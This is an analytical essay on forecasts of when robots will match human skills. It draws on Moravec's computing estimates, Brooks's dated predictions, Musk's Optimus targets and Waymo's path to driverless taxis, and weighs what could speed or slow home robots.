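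Moravec's forecast began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina does some processing before it sends signals to the brain. About ten times a second, it reports whether there is an edge or a movement at each of about a million points in the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this for one point. A computer that imitated the retina would therefore have to carry out

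1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He equated the work of Deep Blue's chess chips to 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal, the figures agree if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec thought this plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it, so the check is weak.

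Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also grew over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 1 trillion a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion, and in the 1990s he scaled up by volume and got 100 trillion. Underestimating the target a hundredfold would delay reaching it by only ten years if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.

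Moravec expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach 100 trillion instructions a second before 2030. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 5090, that can do about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 money. The forecast was close, though a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind.

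He was much less accurate about robots. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec predicted small robot vacuum cleaners that would return to a dock to recharge, and iRobot began selling the Roomba two years later. He expected cleaning robots with arms to follow, and perhaps by 2010 "universal robots" as big as people that could do almost any simple chore. He thought these would need only 5 billion instructions a second. Home computers were faster than that well before 2010, but nobody had built such a robot by 2026. Computing power was evidently not enough without the training data and sensors that robots still lack.

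Moravec's longer forecast is still open. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. Machines learned to hold a conversation much sooner than they learned to use their hands, though he had put both abilities at the same height.

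Other researchers also misjudged which skills machines would learn first. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker in just under six years, and write a good high-school essay in just under ten. Language models were writing such essays by the end of 2022, while robots that do household laundry were still at the laboratory stage in 2026.

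### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen. These are the main ones about robots and driverless taxis, with his comments from 2026:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick people up and drop them off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Seemed to arrive in 2024, but remote staff help the cars |
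| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, because it won't happen in 2027 |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | 2028 | Correct, with no reliable demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | No laboratory demonstration yet |
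| Dexterous robot hands that are generally available | 2030, and by 2040 "I hope" | Still open, with slow progress on jointed hands |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), published that July, he settled several predictions early because he saw no chance of the events happening in time.

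His record is good evidence that the companies he was answering were too optimistic. It is weaker evidence of when dexterous robots will arrive, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" would still be correct if the robot came in 2060. His prediction about hands is more informative because it also includes a latest date, though he offered that date only as a hope.

Brooks also judges his own predictions, and his verdict on driverless taxis depends heavily on how he defines "driverless". He does not count Waymo's cars, because remote staff can tell them to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way. Those staff affect the cost of the service. But a 2018 prediction that people in San Francisco would be hailing cars with nobody at the wheel by 2024 would have been more accurate than Brooks's.

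In March 2025 he added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly in the meantime. He set no threshold for "pathetic", so he and a robot maker could disagree in 2036 about whether the same machine met his description.

### Musk's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk has repeatedly moved back his dates for Optimus. In July 2024 he said Tesla would have useful robots working in its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped it would be making many more for other companies in 2026. In March 2025 he told employees Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 that year. Tesla probably fell well short. Estimates by Epoch AI's researchers and MERICS imply that all makers outside China together built only about 3,000 humanoids in 2025.

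Fortune (2025) reported that Musk planned to start selling Optimus in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that sales to the public would start by the end of 2027 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

Even if Tesla meets the new date, the robot it sells may not be able to do housework by itself. Brooks notes that humanoid makers' current plans for customers' homes all involve a person operating the robot remotely. Sales dates are therefore a poor guide to when robots will have the skill to work on their own.

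### From the desert to San Francisco

Self-driving cars are closer to finished than any other robot that has to cope with the ordinary world. Brooks first saw one in 1987, in a talk where the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a vehicle driving itself on a motorway near Munich. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip across the United States, while researchers controlled its speed.

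DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three contests for driverless vehicles. In 2004 none of the 15 vehicles finished a 142-mile desert course, and the best got a little over seven miles. The following year five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course on the streets of a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles.

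Google started its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009. Brooks rode in one of its cars on a California freeway in 2012. But the company didn't open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Many executives had expected to move faster. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions they had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

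Waymo had grown to five US cities by the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* reports that by August 2026 it had licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. A year earlier, one compilation of its public statements had put its whole fleet at about 1,800. But Waymo pulled back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to an hours-long traffic jam as people came to watch fireworks.

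The safety figures are encouraging but come mostly from Waymo itself. Its researchers reported in 2025 that over their first 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had about 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places.

### What took the time?

Much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went on rare events, such as fatal crashes. American drivers travel about 80 million miles for each death, so Waymo's 56.7 million miles were too few to compare deaths. If a company's cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, they would have an e^(−240/80), or about 5 per cent, chance of covering 240 million miles without a death. The company would therefore need to cover roughly that distance without a death to show convincingly that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred test cars driving 150 miles a day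 would take about 44 years to do this, while 1,800 cars would take about two and a half years.

Unusual situations also cause trouble when nobody gets hurt. In November 2025 a delivery truck was parked outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its side. A Waymo car with no passengers tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it to make it back away, but it tried twice more before turning round, probably with help from a remote worker. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and taken another route.

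A month later a power cut darkened many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo had built in these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and a system reliable enough for a small fleet failed in a large one.

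Regulation caused some delay to self-driving cars, mostly after something had gone wrong. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended the service that year and ended it in December 2024. Authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets over traffic jams, interference with emergency services and injuries to bystanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Waymo kept operating, so the rules did not make a robotaxi service impossible.

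Cost has mainly affected how fast the service can spread. Waymo raised $5.6 billion for expansion, and its revenue was running at about $350 million a year when Brooks wrote his January scorecard. It pays remote staff, and it pays gig workers about $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether such services become profitable. The companies don't publish that rate, but he writes that the cars are believed to need help every few miles.

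### Where the comparison breaks down

Driving is physically simpler than handling objects. A driver controls steering, power and brakes, and tries to keep the car from hitting anything. Brooks contrasts these three controls with the roughly 80 joints of a humanoid robot. Self-driving cars also had plenty of recorded driving to learn from.

On the other hand, a robot that drops a towel doesn't endanger anyone, so a company can start selling robots for some jobs long before they would be safe enough to drive a taxi. The robots still have to be fairly reliable. Moravec recalled that factories rejected mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but would tolerate one mistake every six months.

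Driving is also a single job with rules and road markings, so it was fairly clear what a finished system had to do. Handling objects covers thousands of jobs, and robots will probably master them at very different times. Companies already use robots to pick items in warehouses, but nobody has sold a robot that can cook an ordinary dinner in a kitchen it hasn't seen before.

Waymo opened its first public service without drivers 13 years after the 2007 contest. If home robots were now where cars were in 2007, the same interval would put a first public service in about 2039. But the cars in that contest had to combine most of the main skills of town driving in one run, and robots have not yet done the equivalent for housework, which suggests a later date. Against that, engineers now have much better learning methods than they had in 2007, so progress may be faster. The late 2030s is a reasonable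 guess for homes, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

### What could shorten the gap

Robots already at work could collect the data their successors need. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, but engineers can copy what one robot has learned to all the others. A Californian robotics executive told the Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data faster than YouTube gains video. The claim looks too high in hours of video, since 10,000 robots would record at most 10,000 years of activity a year, about a third of what people upload to YouTube. It would hold if each robot had more than three cameras and the executive counted each camera's video separately.

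Workers in low-wage countries already oversee small fleets of partly autonomous delivery vehicles. With similar oversight, robots could start earning money while they are still learning.

Falling prices would make large fleets easier to afford. The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72 per cent, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, equivalent to halving about every 13 months. Ludovic Righetti's laboratory at New York University paid about $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent now costs about $50,000. Makers have benefited from electric motors developed for drones and batteries developed for cars.

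However, Unitree's price drop is partly due to the much smaller and cheaper model it introduced in 2024. Brooks also doubts that robots can follow the path of computers, which became cheaper as engineers made their components smaller. A machine that lifts real loads can't keep shrinking. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks thinks today's robots might be about four times larger than they need to be, so they may be able to shrink by that factor only once.

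Price may not be the main obstacle. Damon Binder's method compares a robot's price with a wage of $30 an hour. By that method, even a $50,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed would pay for itself in about 6,700 hours, less than a year of continuous work. But if a person had to stand beside it all day, it might never pay for itself.

AI could also speed up robotics research by writing control programs, designing parts and analysing failed trials. Computer design sped up in a similar way in the 1980s. Moravec noted that as computers took over more of the steps in designing new computers, the time needed to bring out a new generation fell from two years to less than nine months.

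Physical trials limit how much AI can speed up robotics research. If half the time in a robotics project goes on trials with real machines, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. To go much faster, researchers would need simulators accurate enough to replace most trials, or laboratories where robots run and reset the trials themselves. Early versions of both exist, but simulators are still weakest at modelling contact between objects.

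### What could lengthen it

Making robots safe near people may be harder than it looks. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. If somebody presses such a button on a humanoid balancing on two legs, the robot may fall on them. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics had a similar problem with robot arms, which could have dropped onto a worker when the power went off. Its engineers designed a circuit that made the unpowered motors act as brakes. According to Brooks, nobody has yet found an equivalent for a falling humanoid.

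Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, and many are doing so. But a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, and elderly care is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids. Wheels would remove much of the risk of falling but would make stairs difficult.

Robots also have to keep working for years. One of Rethink's Sawyer robots, which had an arm but no legs, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, or about four years without stopping. A hand with many small joints and cables has more parts that can fail, and it would wear faster in a greasy kitchen or outdoors. A good artificial sense of touch would be hard to build even if it didn't have to last for years in such conditions.

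Brooks believes that people underestimate how long each stage takes between a research idea and its widespread use. By his account, a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and software usually takes another 20 or more to spread widely. Hardware takes longer, and technologies such as home electricity and shipping containers needed over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different.

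His examples justify caution, but they don't settle the question. The history of computer design shows that a technology can speed up its own development. Much also depends on the date he counts from. Robot arms date from around 1960, so the decades he allows for research have already passed, unless the learning methods of the 2020s count as a new idea.

### Current forecasts

The forecasts now in circulation are hard to compare because they concern different achievements:

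| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public by the end of 2027 | Sales, whatever the robot can do |
| Alex Gajewski of Pantograph | 2026 | In less than two years | A robot that can assemble copies of itself |
| A humanoid company's chief executive, as reported by Brooks | By the end of 2025 | 2030 | Robots in 10 per cent of US households |
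| Ajeya Cotra | 2026 | Plausible in 5 to 10 years | AIs that could keep themselves running without people |
| Understanding AI | 2026 | Many years, maybe decades | Robots that are general, reliable, cheap and safe enough for ordinary work |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Beyond 2036 | Robots in use still far less dexterous than people |

The forecast about households is the easiest to rule out. Ten per cent of US households is about 13 million. To reach that by 2030, production would have to more than triple every year from about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, even if every robot went to an American home.

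Gajewski's and Musk's forecasts are for around the same time, but Gajewski's is much bolder, because a company can sell a robot that can't do much. Gajewski's forecast also depends on robot models improving over the next few years as language models have. Cotra's forecast is a judgement about what is plausible, so she could still think a later date more likely. Brooks's forecast is compatible with hers if, as Binder argues, a robot economy could run on simple grippers and specialised tools.

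Several results would favour the optimists. One would be a single robot model that could do most of the tasks on Benjie Holson's second list without new demonstrations for each. Another would be a robot that worked for a month in unfamiliar homes with a remote operator stepping in less than once a day, as counted by someone other than its maker. If robots learned to insert keys and plug in flexible cables without a sense of touch, Brooks's main technical argument would be much weaker.

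The pessimists' case would be stronger if humanoid robots kept getting cheaper but most were still used for entertainment, research and data collection in 2030. It would be stronger still if companies collected a hundred times as much data and their robots became only slightly better at handling unfamiliar objects. Toyota's experiments showed no such levelling-off.

Brooks expects many successful "humanoid" robots by about 2040, but thinks they will have wheels, a varying number of arms, and often simple grippers or suction cups. If such a robot could clean any kitchen, he would have been right about its shape and probably its hands, but the gap would still have closed for most of the work that people want robots to do.
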